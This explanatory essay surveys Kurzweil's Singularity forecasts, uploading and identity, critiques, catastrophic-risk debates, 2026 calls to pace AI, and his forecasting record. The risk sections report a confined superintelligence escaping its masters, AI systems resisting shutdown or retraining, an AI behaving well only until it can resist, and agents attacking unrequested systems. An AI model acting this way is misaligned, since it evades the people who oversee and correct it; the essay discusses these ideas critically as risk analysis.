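The second and third claims together imply that the man with the replaced brain is Ray. If he is, the fourth claim implies that the copy is Ray too, which contradicts the first claim.

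In 2001 Kurzweil concluded that gradual replacement also ends the person. But the body constantly replaces its particles, so the same reasoning implies that someone who merely resembles him is constantly replacing him. He left the puzzle open. He later took a side in *How to Create a Mind*, writing that a person survives as long as the pattern of information continues, whatever it is made of, though he called this a leap of faith. For the 2020 anniversary collection, he chose an essay that leaves the puzzle open again.

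On a continuity view of identity, the fourth claim is wrong because identity depends on history as well as present make-up. If an owner replaces a ship's planks over the years, it remains the same ship, but a perfect replica would be a different one. For a similar reason, Chalmers thinks gradual replacement is the form of uploading most likely to preserve the person. But it is hard to say how gradual the replacement must be. Replacing 86 billion neurons over ten years means replacing about 270 a second, and doing it in an hour means 24 million a second. It is hard to believe that a person survives at one speed and dies at a slightly higher one, so a defender of continuity may have to accept that survival comes in degrees.

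Someone who holds the pattern view can follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that identity is not what matters in survival. The original and the copy cannot both be identical to the man who went to sleep, since they are not identical to each other. But each continues his memories and character as fully as anyone does after a night's sleep, and Parfit thought people had reason to care only about this. Once both are awake, their lives diverge, so destroying the original kills someone. A person who agreed with Parfit might therefore consent to a scan that destroyed the brain at once, but would have good reason to object to being destroyed the next morning, after the copy had woken up.

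In Kurzweil's plan, adding devices to a living brain preserves the person on either view, at least at first, but restoring a backup after an explosion saves the person only on the pattern view. Both parts of the plan also assume that the machine is conscious, which Searle would deny.

Kurzweil takes the pattern view furthest in his plan to recreate his father, a musician who died in 1970. He has 50 boxes of his father's papers and belongings, and hopes that an AI will combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him. He told an interviewer the result would be "more like my father than my father would be, were he to live". If each box held 2,500 pages of 2,000 characters, the papers would contain 250 million bytes. Kurzweil put a scan of his own brain at thousands of trillions of bytes, at least four million times as much. A program built from the boxes could resemble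 his father, but it would have almost none of the pattern that Kurzweil says a person is.

Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist at McGill University, thinks nobody knows how much detail an upload would need. Neurons differ in their ion channels and active genes as well as their connections, and a simulated brain would also need a body and a world. He worries most about the early attempts. A small mismatch between signals from the eyes and ears is enough to cause nausea, so imperfect uploads that could feel anything might suffer horribly before someone switched them off.

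### Religion, motive and choice

Critics often compare the merger to religious beliefs about the end of the world. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray discusses it alongside the Victorian researchers who looked for proof of an afterlife in séances and the Bolsheviks who preserved Lenin's corpse. He sees the Singularity as a version of old apocalyptic myths in which a great event interrupts history. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, also finds apocalyptic elements in Kurzweil and Moravec: a flawed world, its imminent transformation, and new bodies for those who enter the next one. Honigmann (2024), reviewing Kurzweil's latest book for *The Spectator*, calls him the Singularity's "principal proselytiser".

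The likeness is real, but it does not make any premise false. Becker suggests that Kurzweil's grief for his father drives his work. That may explain why Kurzweil wants nanobots, but it is not evidence about whether they can work. Kevin Kelly suggested that forecasters tend to expect salvation just before they would otherwise die, and Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this idea in 2012 against 95 predictions about AI and found no such tendency.

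Gray also objects, apart from any question of motive, that uploaded minds would run on physical machines, which need electricity, repairs and a functioning society. A war or an economic collapse could erase the minds, so a backup would last no longer than the institutions that maintain it.

Kurzweil answers the charge that his views are religious by explaining how he reached them. He was an inventor who needed to know what technology would be available when his products were ready, and he says his picture of the future "really falls out of these models". This is a good answer about motive, and unlike most prophecies, his forecasts have dates by which they can be proved wrong. But he weakens his answer elsewhere. *The Singularity Is Near* recounts a conversation in which Bill Gates calls his optimism almost a religious faith, and Kurzweil replies that people need a new religion. In *The Six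 Epochs* he defines a "singularitarian" as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, which leaves no room for a reader who understands the argument, thinks about it and rejects it.

Two contributors to the 2002 collection *Are We Spiritual Machines?* attack Kurzweil's reasoning. One of them, William Dembski, a mathematician who argues for intelligent design, holds that a machine is only its material parts and their interactions, and that matter can never satisfy the human longing for freedom, immortality and God. Kurzweil replies that patterns of matter can have properties that their parts lack. Dembski's objection will persuade only readers who already believe that people are more than matter.

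The biochemist Michael Denton argues that the parts of an organism form and maintain one another, while people assemble machines from separately made parts. In gradual replacement, an artificial neuron would therefore have to keep growing and adjusting to its neighbours, as a living one does. Kurzweil answers that engineers can copy biology's methods, including self-organisation. Denton gives a reason to expect the work to be hard but does not show that it is impossible.

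Jaron Lanier's main complaint is about human agency. In Becker's chapter, Lanier says that ideas like Kurzweil's are "guiding principles, not just amusements" for many influential people in technology. He has argued elsewhere that people who treat computers as an independent force stop holding the makers responsible and lower their own standards to make machines seem intelligent. Becker likewise argues that Moore's law lasted because executives chose to spend enormous sums on it. He complains that Kurzweil writes about what people will do without ever considering what they might choose to do.

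Kurzweil can answer that competition leaves companies and countries little choice. In 2024 he also wrote that a good outcome depends on meeting ethical, social and political challenges. But he still takes the merger as given and leaves people to decide only how safely it happens.

The question of choice is sharpest in the sixth epoch. Kurzweil estimates that the matter of the universe could perform about 10^90 calculations a second, and Becker replies that converting it into computers would mean destroying nature. Kurzweil had already offered a compromise, in which computers would use 0.01 per cent of the universe's mass and energy and still perform 10^86 calculations a second. Becker doubts he means it, because Kurzweil so often writes of saturating matter with intelligence. Becker also asks who would have the right to decide. Kurzweil trusts an intelligence that large to preserve whatever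 natural processes it considers important, which leaves the decision to the machines and the people who have merged with them.

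## The dark version: machines or their makers do catastrophic harm

Someone who believes everything Kurzweil says about the power of future machines may find that power frightening. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, when Kurzweil was arguing with Searle about whether robots could be conscious. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy thought it understated the dangers and explained why in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for *Wired*.

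Joy's fear of robots rests on the same forecasts as Kurzweil's hope. Joy had expected Moore's law to reach physical limits around 2010, until a physicist told him in 1999 that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. He then estimated that by 2030 manufacturers could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough computing power to build an intelligent robot, which could then make improved copies of itself. If hardware or software takes longer to develop than Kurzweil expects, this danger and the benefits he predicts are both further off.

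### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy also worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Like robots, their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected the newer technologies to need little more than knowledge, so small groups could use them to cause mass destruction.

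Joy was partly right about biology. In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by post, for about $100,000. The team members were expert virologists, so their success does not show that amateurs could do the same. In nanotechnology, Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one.

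The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most describes a quieter outcome. It is a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. In Kaczynski's scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society becomes too complicated for anyone to run without them. Switching the machines off would then amount to suicide, even though nobody had deliberately handed over power and no machine had seized it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call this permanent disempowerment and treat it as a distinct kind of catastrophe. People might remain alive and even prosperous but have no realistic way to regain control.

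Joy did not trust technical defences. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the planet, but Joy thought it might attack living things. He called instead for "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, made before the 1972 international convention against them. This precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme. Joy knew that enforcement would be difficult, especially where forbidden work looks like legitimate business. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, even if they compromised some privacy and trade secrets, and an ethical code for scientists similar to the Hippocratic oath.

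Max More, a philosopher who advocates human enhancement, objected in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought it unrealistic to expect voluntary relinquishment and believed that enforcing relinquishment would be a nightmare.

Kurzweil accepted Joy's account of the danger but not his remedy. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) says he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. But he argues that abandoning biotechnology would mean abandoning people with cancer. He also argues that nanotechnology results from many separate efforts to make things smaller, so no one could cancel it as a single project. In his view, companies and countries that gave up such research would commit "economic suicide", and a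 broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise.

The last argument fits poorly with Kurzweil's own law of accelerating returns. If most countries obeyed a ban, terrorists working in secret would have far fewer tools and discoveries from others to build on, which might slow them a great deal.

### Kurzweil's own account of the danger

Kurzweil discusses the dangers at length in both *The Singularity Is Near* and *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He regards engineered pathogens as the most immediate. In October 2005, he and Joy wrote an article in *The New York Times* condemning the publication of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in a US government database.

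For runaway replicators, which Joy and others call "grey goo", he works out a worst case. All life on Earth contains about 10^45 carbon atoms. If each replicator needs a million of them, there is enough carbon for 10^39 replicators, and a single one could reach that number in

log2(10^39) ≈ 130 doublings.

At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take about three and a half hours. Kurzweil accepts that it would take weeks in practice, because the replicators would have to travel around the world. But an attacker could let them spread thinly first, until they made up about one part in 10^15 of living matter. The remaining 50 doublings would then take less than an hour and a half. The calculation assumes that self-copying assemblers are possible, which Smalley denied. If he was right, the danger disappears, but so does much of the nanotechnology that Kurzweil is counting on.

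Kurzweil has fewer answers for hostile AI than for any other danger. "Inherently there will be no absolute protection against strong AI," he writes in the 2005 book, because a machine more intelligent than people could get around any barrier they designed. He concedes this again in the 2024 book, where he distinguishes deliberate misuse from two kinds of accident, in which developers give a system the wrong goal or the system learns harmful ways of pursuing the right one.

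He offers four remedies, which work better against some of these dangers than others. One is a narrower form of relinquishment. Under a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute, engineers would not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. They could also use a "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator must get its instructions from a secure central server each time it makes a copy. Factories would lose little by following such rules, since they don't need machines that can survive in the wild. But the rules work only if the replicators aren't intelligent enough to get the instructions another way. The rules help much less with strong AI, because the general ability that makes a system useful also makes it dangerous.

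Another remedy is defensive technology, and Kurzweil's example is the response to computer viruses. He estimated in 2000 that the harm viruses did was less than 0.1 per cent of the good that computers and networks did, and he expected people to respond far more vigorously to a threat that could kill them. But people can restore an infected computer from a backup, which they can't do for the victims of a plague. Defenders can also fall behind even when they work quickly. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until eleven months later, after the disease had killed more than 1.5 million people.

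Kurzweil also wants many developers to work openly in a free market. He thinks that customers will then shape AI to suit widely held values at each step, and that secret government programmes would be more dangerous. This would keep any one group from controlling the technology, but it would also create more chances for something to go wrong. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one is

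1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 20 developers each run an independent 1 per cent risk a year of building a system that goes wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent a year. Having many developers is safer if their other systems can contain the one that goes wrong, but more dangerous if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Customers also cannot reject a harmful goal they cannot detect.

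His last remedy is for humans to merge with machines. Strong AI "will reflect our values because it will be us", he wrote in 2005. But by his own timetable, strong AI comes before the merger. The values people would bring to a merger also include Kaczynski's. Vinge feared that technology for amplifying individual minds would create a sinister elite, because evolution has left humans inclined to treat competition as a matter of life and death.

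### Why intelligence need not bring kindness

Vinge also doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. The prisoner would eventually think of advice that helped the masters but also let the prisoner escape.

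This matters only if the machine wants something its makers do not. Nick Bostrom argues that it could, because intelligence and goals are separate. Suppose that a machine chooses the action a for which

Σ P(o | a)·U(o)

is largest. Here o stands for each possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to it, and U(o) is how much the machine values it. Greater intelligence improves the machine's estimates of P and lets it consider more actions, but nothing in the formula makes U more humane. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, even making as many paperclips as possible.

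He adds that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same things along the way, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after someone has switched the machine off. Yudkowsky says such a machine would neither love nor hate people, but could use their atoms for something else. He also doubts that developers can choose a machine's goals, because training rewards a system's behavior without settling which goals it develops. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception. If machines improve themselves as quickly as he expects, humans would not have time to change the machines' goals by merging with them.

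The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it does not show that a dangerous combination of intelligence and goals is likely. Kurzweil hopes that AI will adopt the values of the human culture it learns from. In 2024 he pointed to long-term declines in violence and the spread of democracy as signs that values improve along with knowledge. But part of that progress may have come from people's need to trade with their neighbours and avoid their revenge. A machine much more powerful than everyone else would have neither reason to restrain itself.

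The AI researcher Ben Goertzel goes further than Kurzweil, calling the orthogonality thesis dishonest and misleading in Shapira's interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He thinks a superintelligence might well develop compassionate values even if it started out nasty, but admits he has not quite managed to convince himself of this.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. The behaviour of current AIs is some evidence against the idea that training usually produces malice. But developers can still retrain or replace these systems, and one that behaved well only for that reason might stop once it was powerful enough to resist.

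The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who also estimated the brain's computing needs, tried to put a number on the danger in 2021. He asked how likely it was that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build AI able to plan and act strategically | 65% |
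| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10. These are one person's judgements, but the list shows where people disagree. Someone who shared Kurzweil's confidence in human values might lower the third figure to 10 per cent, which would cut the product to just over 1 per cent. Yudkowsky would put most of the figures close to 100. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step, such as a system that causes serious harm, is not evidence for the whole path to extinction.

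The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett thought the debate distracted people from a nearer danger. In a 2015 essay for Edge, he compared the Singularity to an urban legend and wrote that the real danger was "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He worried that doctors and others would lose skills they no longer practised and then be unable to notice a machine's mistakes. Other critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, say that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

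Dennett's scenario is close to Kaczynski's, except that Dennett's machines are incompetent. Better machines make fewer mistakes but also give people more reason to depend on them, so progress since 2015 has not removed his worry. The complaint about distraction is a reasonable point about priorities but does not show that the larger danger is imaginary.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

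Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He does not want companies to stop training models. He thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

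Some people who build these systems agree. Amodei's essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of leading AI companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote earlier in September that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards. Sam Altman promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", but neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

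Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. China has some reason for suspicion, because Amodei supports restricting its access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. It is hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with a rival while trying to keep it behind. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about how soon superhuman AI will come, both think that if the United States will need a global treaty, it should stop antagonising China.

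In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, criticises him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate and argues that the company's race towards superintelligence makes its competitors race too.

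Amodei's plan resembles Joy's in relying on inspection, but it asks people to give up much less:

| Proposal | What developers would give up | For how long | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | The most dangerous technologies and the research behind them | Indefinitely | Inspectors and whistleblowers |
| Kurzweil, 2000 | Narrow classes of machine, such as replicators that can survive in the wild | Indefinitely | Regulators and the profession |
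| Amodei, 2026 | Some of the speed at which AI improves | Until safety work catches up | Evaluators inside each company |

Amodei is closer to Kurzweil than to Joy in one respect. He does not propose abandoning any field of research, and he fears that less responsible developers would take the lead if the careful ones stopped. But he would slow the growth of AI's general abilities, which Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment would not restrict.

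Inspection should also be easier than Joy expected, for now. He worried about technologies that needed no large facilities, but companies train the most capable models in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. This advantage will shrink. If hardware keeps improving at the 49 per cent a year that Epoch AI measured, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost $10 million in less than twelve years, and sooner if training methods improve. Anyone who steals a finished model avoids the cost of training.

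In 2023, Kurzweil did not sign a stricter proposal, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought the criterion "too vague to be practical" and warned that those who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that carried on. He preferred more tailored safety measures that would not hold up research in medicine and other fields. Embedded evaluators are one such measure, and a company can admit them without waiting for its rivals. The rest of Amodei's plan faces the coordination problem that Kurzweil described. If governments solved it, they could set the pace of AI, and Kurzweil's predicted dates would depend on what they allowed.

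## How Kurzweil's forecasts have fared

Kurzweil has published dated forecasts since 1990, and enough of the dates have passed to judge how reliable he is. His supporters usually quote an accuracy rate of 86%, which comes from Kurzweil's own marking of predictions from one of his books. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis calls the rate "stunning" in a passage quoted in Luu's review of futurists' records, and RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* repeated the figure in March 2026. Volunteers who marked predictions from the same book gave him less than half that score.

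### How to score a forecast

Forecasters who state probabilities are the easiest to score. If someone gives an event the probability p, the usual measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Low scores are better, and a person who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. A person who always says 90 per cent averages 0.09 if nine in ten of the events happen, but 0.41 if only half do. The score therefore punishes false confidence. Kurzweil rarely attaches probabilities to his predictions, so assessors can only count how many came true.

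The number of correct predictions depends on how assessors divide up the text. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer assessor marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true, which gives a score of 50 per cent although the only surprising claim failed. Predictions can also depend on one another, so a forecaster who is right about the speed of chips can be counted right a dozen times.

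When a prediction uses words such as "common" or "routinely", whether it came true depends largely on the marker's judgement. The best test would be to compare Kurzweil's predictions with what other well-informed people expected in 1999, because getting 40 per cent of bold predictions right may take more skill than getting 95 per cent of safe ones right. None of the assessments of Kurzweil makes that comparison.

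### Marks for 2009 and 2019

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction essentially correct if he expected it to come true within a few years, which he thought fair because the book made its forecasts by decade. His figure of 86 per cent combines the first two groups. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier counted only 108 predictions in the same book and rated 102 of them, or 94 per cent, correct or essentially correct.

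Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, wanted assessors with no stake in the result, and published their verdicts in 2013 in *Assessing Kurzweil*. A companion post with the same title describes the method. Armstrong split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers online. They rated the statements in random order on a five-point scale from true to false, making 531 assessments in all.

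Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years and told the volunteers not to mark down obvious statements, but to give ambiguous ones no benefit of the doubt. They were to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia marked 171 of the statements, choosing which to assess.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made more than 3,000 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

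| Assessors | Forecasts for | True or nearly true | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers may have missed products that Kurzweil knew about, and people who sign up to mark a famous futurist may not be neutral. Even if every verdict the nine volunteers left undecided had gone his way, he would have scored only 54 per cent. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp, who reviewed the 2009 list for *Forbes*, also found most of it wrong. Knapp's examples included the prediction of continued economic expansion, which came due during a severe recession. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. *The errors, insights and lessons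 of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used Kurzweil's record as one of five case studies.

The lower marks for 2019 could mean that Kurzweil predicts the right things too early. His 1999 forecast for 2029 would come true in 2039 if he is always ten years early, or in 2059 if change takes twice as long as he expects. Researchers could check whether his predictions were early or simply wrong by marking the old lists again every few years.

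A reader who commented on the 2013 results noticed that Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware and biology. Computer chips made of carbon nanotubes had not arrived by 2019, while speech recognition and machine translation had become useful only a few years earlier, roughly when he said they would. This pattern makes his 2029 forecast more credible, because it is mostly about software, but makes the merger less credible, because it needs new hardware inside living brains.

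### A hit, a miss and a dispute

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. Chess programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human players hardly improved, so he could estimate when the programs would overtake them. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Kurzweil had a measured trend and a fixed target, and nobody could argue about whether the event had happened. The 2029 forecast lacks a measured trend, because no rating shows how far a program is from human intelligence.

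For 2019, Kurzweil predicted a widely available and fully convincing "all-enveloping tactile environment", meaning virtual reality that people could feel all over their bodies. Every volunteer who assessed this prediction marked it false. The headsets on sale that year offered pictures, sound and some vibration in the hand controllers. The volunteers were unanimous on only four other statements, which were also about virtual presence and also marked false.

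The disputed case is his forecast that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Kurzweil marks it correct, pointing to phones in jacket pockets, music players clipped to blouses, and health monitors woven into underwear. He argues that portable computers in the 1990s were heavy and carried under the arm. He did foresee that computers would become small and personal. But a phone carried in a pocket is not embedded in clothing, and an investor who believed him in 1999 might have put money into electronic clothes instead of phones. Kurzweil still expected more than better phones in 2005, when, according to Marcott in *Prediction*, he told a TED audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in everyday things.

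### The wager with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has unusually exact terms because of his bet with Mitch Kapor. In 2002 the bet became the first on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation. Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

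Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, sets out the rules. Three judges interview four candidates by text message: one computer and three people with no implants or other enhancements. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then do two things:

1. It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

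A machine that behaved exactly like a person could still fail the second condition, the ranking. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet this condition 56 per cent of the time. A session consists of at least three trials, and the rules do not set how many the computer has to pass. With three independent trials, it would meet the ranking condition at least once 92 per cent of the time, but in all three only 18 per cent. A committee with one member from each side and a third in the middle decides the detailed procedures, so its choice of how many trials the computer must pass could determine who wins the bet.

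Both men give their reasons in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil 2002). Kapor argues that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about bodies, senses and feelings is tacit, so a machine will not learn it from books. A smart judge could expose the machine by asking about these. He also doubts that the mind is only information processing, since hormones regulate emotion and emotion shapes thought.

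Kurzweil relies on his hardware trend and reverse engineering the brain. He holds that no set of tricks could pass a properly designed test, because a judge can move quickly between all areas of human knowledge. He admits the machine has a harder task than the people, since it must invent a life story and keep it consistent for hours.

Kapor was right that most human knowledge is unwritten, but he underestimated how much of it shows in what people write. Language models can describe a stubbed toe or an awkward dinner convincingly. No one has yet tested, under the wager's rules, whether they can do it for two hours against a judge looking for mistakes.

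The bet is still open. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett 2020), a question about it on the forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 85 per cent in October 2025, with 525 forecasters. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a prediction market on Manifold that pays out only if the foundation declares Kurzweil the winner, stood at 60 per cent in July 2025.

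### What a five-minute test can show

People have already claimed several times that a machine passed the Turing test. In 2014, organisers at the University of Reading said that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after it fooled a third of its judges. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed, published his own conversation with the chatbot, and expected a long run of dubious claims. The organisers had set the pass mark at fooling 30 per cent of judges after five minutes of conversation. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing gave those figures as a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as the standard for passing.

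The strongest claim so far comes from a study released in 2025 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. *PNAS* published the peer-reviewed version in May 2026, according to PsyPost. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts, reports 284 participants, with eight rounds each.

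Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of its games when researchers told it to play a particular kind of human character. Without this instruction, the figure was about 36 per cent, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds GPT‑4.5 Can Be Mistaken for a Human*. A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent, so the GPT-4.5 character seemed more human to judges than the real people did. Judges who said they knew a lot about language models were no better at identifying the human.

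But judges also chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23 per cent of its games. A test in which ELIZA beats a real person nearly a quarter of the time leaves the judges very little to go on. They had five minutes for two conversations, or two and a half minutes each, while the wager gives them 48 times as long. Suppose that a program has a 10 per cent chance of giving itself away in any two and a half minutes. It survives a short chat 90 per cent of the time, but its chance of surviving two hours is

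0.9^48 ≈ 0.6 per cent.

For a program to have an even chance of lasting two hours without a slip, its chance of a slip in each short stretch could be no higher than 1.4 per cent. This calculation assumes that slips are independent. Real ones are not, and a program that is careful early may stay careful, but the example shows why a good score in a five-minute test is weak evidence of how a program would do in the wager. The published study also includes a 15-minute replication, which is still only an eighth as long as one of the wager's interviews.

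Newer experiments have the same limitation. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested a language model in Finnish because the researchers expected the smaller language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, so the model met the preregistered standard. With so few games, though, judges' true success rate could be as high as two-thirds. Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best system for a human in 38 per cent of English conversations, compared with 87 per cent for human speakers. The wager uses only text, so Kurzweil can win it without a machine that passes by voice.

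### Capability in late 2026

A conversation test also leaves out most of what Kurzweil means by human-level ability. Three widely used measures show how quickly AI systems have been improving at other tasks.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By early 2026 the best models had reached 12 to 16 hours or more. That is about the most METR's current tasks can measure, so METR can no longer use them to rank the newest models. A model that fails half the time is also far from dependable, and most jobs lack the clear instructions and automatic marking of METR's tasks.

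ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in unfamiliar situations through small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent or less. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the software the foundation uses for every model, and 99.9 per cent with software that includes OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory.

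The lower score is better for comparing models because they are all tested under the same conditions, while the higher score better indicates what a customer using OpenAI's tools might get. A near-perfect score at small games does not prove general intelligence, and the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests on one scale. According to Epoch AI's figures, the best model's score rose from about 126 in March 2023 to 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Progress was slower before 2024 and has since been fairly steady, at around 14 or 15 points a year. The index is useful because it can still measure progress when one test becomes too easy. However, no score corresponds to human-level ability, so extending the trend to 2029 cannot show whether Kurzweil is right.

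### Other people's dates

Kurzweil told RIA Novosti that his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 caused alarm in 1999. He recalled that Stanford held a conference for a thousand people to discuss it, and that they thought it would take a hundred years instead of thirty. By May 2026 he thought 2029 might be too cautious, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*. Most forecasters have moved their estimates closer to his, but they disagree widely, partly because they are forecasting different things.

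| Forecaster | Median date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | One system passes a short Turing test, a reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a video game |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | A machine passes a demanding Turing test and matches people at every task |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car |
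| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | AI outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
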